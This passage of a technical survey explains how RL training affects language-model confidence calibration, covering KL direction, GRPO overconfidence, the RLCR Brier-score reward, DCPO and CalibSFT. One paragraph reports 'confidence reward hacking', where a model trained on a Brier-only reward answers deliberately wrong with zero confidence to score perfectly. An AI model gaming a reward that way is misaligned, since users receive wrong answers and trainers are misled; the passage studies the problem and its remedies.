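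The last two rows use forward KL and also become overconfident. The filter is 1.5 times as likely to keep a sample of A as a sample of B, so every round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. Giving each question the same total weight would keep the probability of A at 0.60.

The direction matters if the trainer instead fits a separate tilted target for each question. Forward KL averages those nearly certain targets and returns to about 0.60, while reverse KL gives 0.92. So reverse KL can contribute to overconfidence when a model cannot distinguish questions, but forward KL does not prevent overconfidence if the group's target is already overconfident.

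### Three measures of confidence

Researchers measure confidence from token probabilities, from how often repeated samples give the same answer, or from a number the model writes. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) call these token-based, consistency-based and verbalized confidence.

These three measures of confidence can differ. If a model always answers "Paris" but uses 20 equally likely wordings, each wording has a probability of 5 percent, even though every sample gives the same answer. In the two-answer example, a policy trained with β = 0.01 almost always writes A, but its output could still state 60 percent confidence. Likelihood training encourages calibrated token probabilities, but it makes stated confidence calibrated only if the demonstrations contain calibrated statements of confidence.

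### Calibration after RL

GPT-4 is an early example of lost calibration. OpenAI's 2023 plots of its confidence on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after RL was less so. Pretraining and RL differ in their data and targets as well as in the direction of the divergence, so this comparison cannot show which difference caused the change.

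Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, where its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. They also measured overconfidence by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap wherever confidence exceeded accuracy. This average gap rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Without an entropy bonus, any mixture of correct responses maximizes accuracy, so their claim that an optimal policy must put all its probability on one correct response is too strong. They also prove that the gradient for accuracy conflicts with the gradient for calibration when a model is overconfident. If the model is more confident in correct responses than in wrong ones, making correct responses more common raises its average confidence, which is already too high.

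The proof treats accuracy as fixed when it differentiates the calibration error. Suppose average confidence is 0.95 on correct responses and 0.85 on wrong ones. Raising accuracy from 50 to 60 percent then raises overall average confidence from 0.90 to 0.91, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31. The conflict can explain why a combined reward trades accuracy for lower confidence, but it doesn't fully explain why GRPO increased overconfidence.

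### Does the choice of penalty matter?

Wang and colleagues, who developed f-DPO, prove that two policies that are close in an f-divergence must have similar calibration errors. For KL, the difference in expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is at most

2√(2 KL).

An ECE cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.125 nats. Raising a response's probability from 50 to 75 percent is enough to reach that value. The theorem applies equally to both directions.

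They also measured calibration while training Pythia-2.8B on human preferences with reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and three α-divergences. Calibration error increased during training, and a larger β limited the increase. Their test compares the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response, so it measures confidence about preferences rather than facts.

Changing the penalty also changes the target, so even a clear difference between the penalties would not isolate the effect of the direction. The α-DPG experiment in Lean kept the target fixed while varying the divergence, so a better test would repeat it and measure calibration at each α.

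### Rewards for honest confidence

RL can also train a model to report its confidence honestly. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model writes an answer and a confidence c, and receives

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule.

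In the two-answer example, writing A with a stated confidence of 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.36. Writing A with a confidence of 0.99 earns 0.21, and writing B with a calibrated confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. The best policy without a KL penalty therefore always writes A and states a confidence of 0.6. This stated confidence is calibrated, even though the policy's token probabilities and repeated samples suggest near certainty.

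The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier score alone, an honest answer of A earns −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns a perfect 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this behavior, which they call confidence reward hacking, in training on practical datasets and derived conditions that rule it out. The RLCR reward meets these conditions, but would not if the weight on the Brier score were greater than 1. The Brier score is also needed, because a reward for correctness alone gives no incentive to state confidence honestly.

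Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the confidence thresholds proposed by Kalai and colleagues. Stating a confidence c is like answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaging the scores over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t) on threshold t, gives the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one.

A calibration reward can reduce accuracy. In tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR greatly reduced calibration error compared with GRPO but solved fewer problems. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it matched GRPO's accuracy and had an expected calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model. DCPO still uses group-based RL, so the improvement came from changing the reward for each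 part of the response.

RL can also train a model to give several answers at once. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three possible diagnoses, each with its own confidence. With correctness rewards alone, the model listed an average of 0.79 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 across three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. However, the first diagnosis on the list was correct 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one sample from the single-answer model. Adding the Brier score to the reward improved the calibration of the whole set.

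A proper reward does not guarantee that the model will find the best policy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B, but the model's stated confidence became no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. From an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1 percent, while average confidence fell by only 9.7 percent.

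The cause is the weak policy gradient on rare responses described earlier, which makes low confidence values slow to learn. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore add an SFT stage called CalibSFT before RL. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). For a question with a 40 percent success rate, correct responses get 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average over all responses is 0.4. They then train the model on equal numbers of responses at each confidence level, but train it to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses.

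Starting RL from CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five RL methods tested, with similar accuracy. SFT could teach low confidence values that the model almost never sampled, which is an advantage of forward KL on supplied examples. But CalibSFT also added new confidence targets and balanced the data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the KL direction.
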